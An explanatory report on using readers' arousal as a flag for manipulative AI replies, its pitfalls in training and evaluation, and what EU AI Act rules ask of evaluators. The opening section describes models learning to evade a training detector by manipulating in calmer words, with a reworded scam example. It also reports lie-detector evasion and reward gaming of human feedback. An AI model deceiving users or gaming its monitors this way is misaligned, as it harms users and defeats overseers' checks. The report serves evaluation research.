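A developer with a working arousal score might be tempted to use it in training. Suppose that the training rewards each reply as follows, where λ sets how heavily arousal counts:

reward = user's rating − λ × arousal score

A model can raise this reward by manipulating less or by manipulating in calmer words. "Thieves will empty your account tonight unless you move your money!" could become "As a precaution, please transfer your balance to the account below before midnight." The second version is just as dangerous for a customer who believes it, but much less likely to set off the flag. The same training could also tone down honest warnings, so that a user whose father has signs of a stroke gets a gentle suggestion to see a doctor.

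The flag's measured sensitivity would then no longer apply, because training would have removed only the kind of manipulation that the flag could detect. The falling scores would make the model look safer.

The best evidence that a model can learn to evade a detector used in its training comes from lie detectors. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes models trained with a lie detector that gave lies a probability above 0.999, even when they were in casual language, a foreign language or verse. Some models learned to write technically false replies with evasive wording or partial truths, which received much lower scores. Other training runs produced honest models. The paper concludes that this kind of training is safest when the detector is very accurate and the training keeps the model close to an honest reference model.

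An arousal score would fall far short of the accuracy requirement. A lie detector at least targets the behaviour that developers want to remove, but arousal is only loosely connected to manipulation, so a model can lower its score without becoming more honest.

Users' ratings could make the problem worse. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* warn that a system may learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, because models can "game" human feedback. In the reward above, the ratings could encourage manipulation while the penalty changed only its tone. The guidelines cite research on reward gaming in general rather than experiments on arousal, so they show only that this risk is plausible here.

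Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot with only a hidden incentive influenced people's decisions nearly as much as one that also used explicit psychological strategies, which suggests that calmer manipulation could still work. Optimising for one quality can also change others. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues' method of choosing persuasive replies made the replies slightly less accurate.

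If developers keep the arousal score out of training and use it only to evaluate the finished model, the model is less likely to learn to manipulate in calmer language. But if they test 20 versions and always release the calmest, they are still selecting for calm wording, only more slowly. They should also track false claims, omissions and changes in users' beliefs. If arousal falls while those stay the same, probably only the model's tone has changed.

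### Four possible uses

Evaluators could use arousal to select replies for human review, compare versions of a model, help analyse experiments or decide whether a model passes. An error would do more harm in some of these uses than in others.

For human review, a weak flag can still save time. At a base rate of 1.9%, the assumed flag would select about 210 of every 1,000 replies, of which 13 would be manipulative. A random selection of 210 would include only four. But a cue judge would probably find more with fewer false alarms, so arousal makes more sense as a second check on replies that the judge has flagged. A company that screens live conversations also can't test readers in a laboratory, so it would have to predict arousal from the text, and such predictions matched people's reported arousal poorly in the two-week chatbot trial. Collecting users' heart rates instead would probably make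 the company subject to the EU's rules on emotion recognition.

Comparing versions of a model may seem safer, because mistakes about single replies matter less in an average. But false alarms hide most of the difference:

share flagged = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

With the assumed error rates, a model that manipulates in 8.8% of replies has 24.4% of its replies flagged. If a new version manipulates half as often, the share falls only to 22.2%, and an evaluator would need nearly 6,000 replies from each version to detect that difference reliably. The share would fall by the same amount if the new version manipulated as often as the old one but wrote its honest replies slightly more calmly, raising specificity from 80% to 82.4%. Arousal can show that two versions affect readers differently, but evaluators would need other evidence to explain why.

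Arousal has a clearer use in human experiments. People who arrive tense may respond differently from people who arrive calm, so researchers can measure arousal before the conversation and adjust for it as a covariate to make their estimates more precise. They should not adjust for arousal measured after the conversation in the same way. If a manipulative reply changes beliefs partly by frightening people, comparing only people who ended up equally frightened would remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure. Arousal after the conversation is better treated as an outcome, or as a possible step between the reply and the change in belief. Mistakes here make one study less informative but don't lead to the release of a dangerous model.

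A pass-or-fail test is the worst of the four uses. A model could fail for properly warning people about medical emergencies, while one that calmly recommended bad pensions could pass. Such a test would also give developers a strong reason to train models for low arousal scores.

### What EU rules ask evaluators to assess

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, but arousal is not part of the legal test. Under Article 5(1)(a), as the Commission's guidelines explain, a practice is illegal only if it meets all four of these conditions:

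1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

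Evidence about arousal could help an evaluator assess the second and third conditions. The guidelines' examples of manipulative techniques include using background sounds or images to make users more anxious. But the evaluator would still have to show that the anxiety impaired users' decisions and that significant harm followed or was likely. Deception can also meet all four conditions without raising arousal.

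The ban applies even if no one intended harm. It can also cover techniques that people notice but can't resist, which makes it broader in one respect than the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. If the manipulation is incidental, the provider can avoid liability if it took appropriate steps to prevent likely harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

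Developers of the most advanced models must also take measures against risks that include harmful manipulation, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

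A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The definition covers persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, especially over several turns of conversation and where people can't reasonably detect the influence.

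Developers who sign the code agree to evaluate a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as access to tools) or effects. Cue rates are evidence about propensities, while changes in belief and behaviour are evidence about effects. Readers' arousal is also an effect, but minor compared with the distorted beliefs and behaviour that concern the code.

A full assessment also has to be scientifically rigorous. Its results should be accurate in the test setting, apply outside it and be reproducible. The code's suggestions for showing accuracy include using large enough samples, controlling for confounders and reporting how well human annotators agree. An arousal flag without a validation study would not meet that standard.

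A developer also could not define an acceptable level of manipulation risk by arousal alone. The code requires measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, and developers may add propensities and other suitable measures. It does allow automated checks during development that need not meet the full standard. A developer could use a text-based arousal score as one of those checks, as long as a low score never replaced the full assessment before release.
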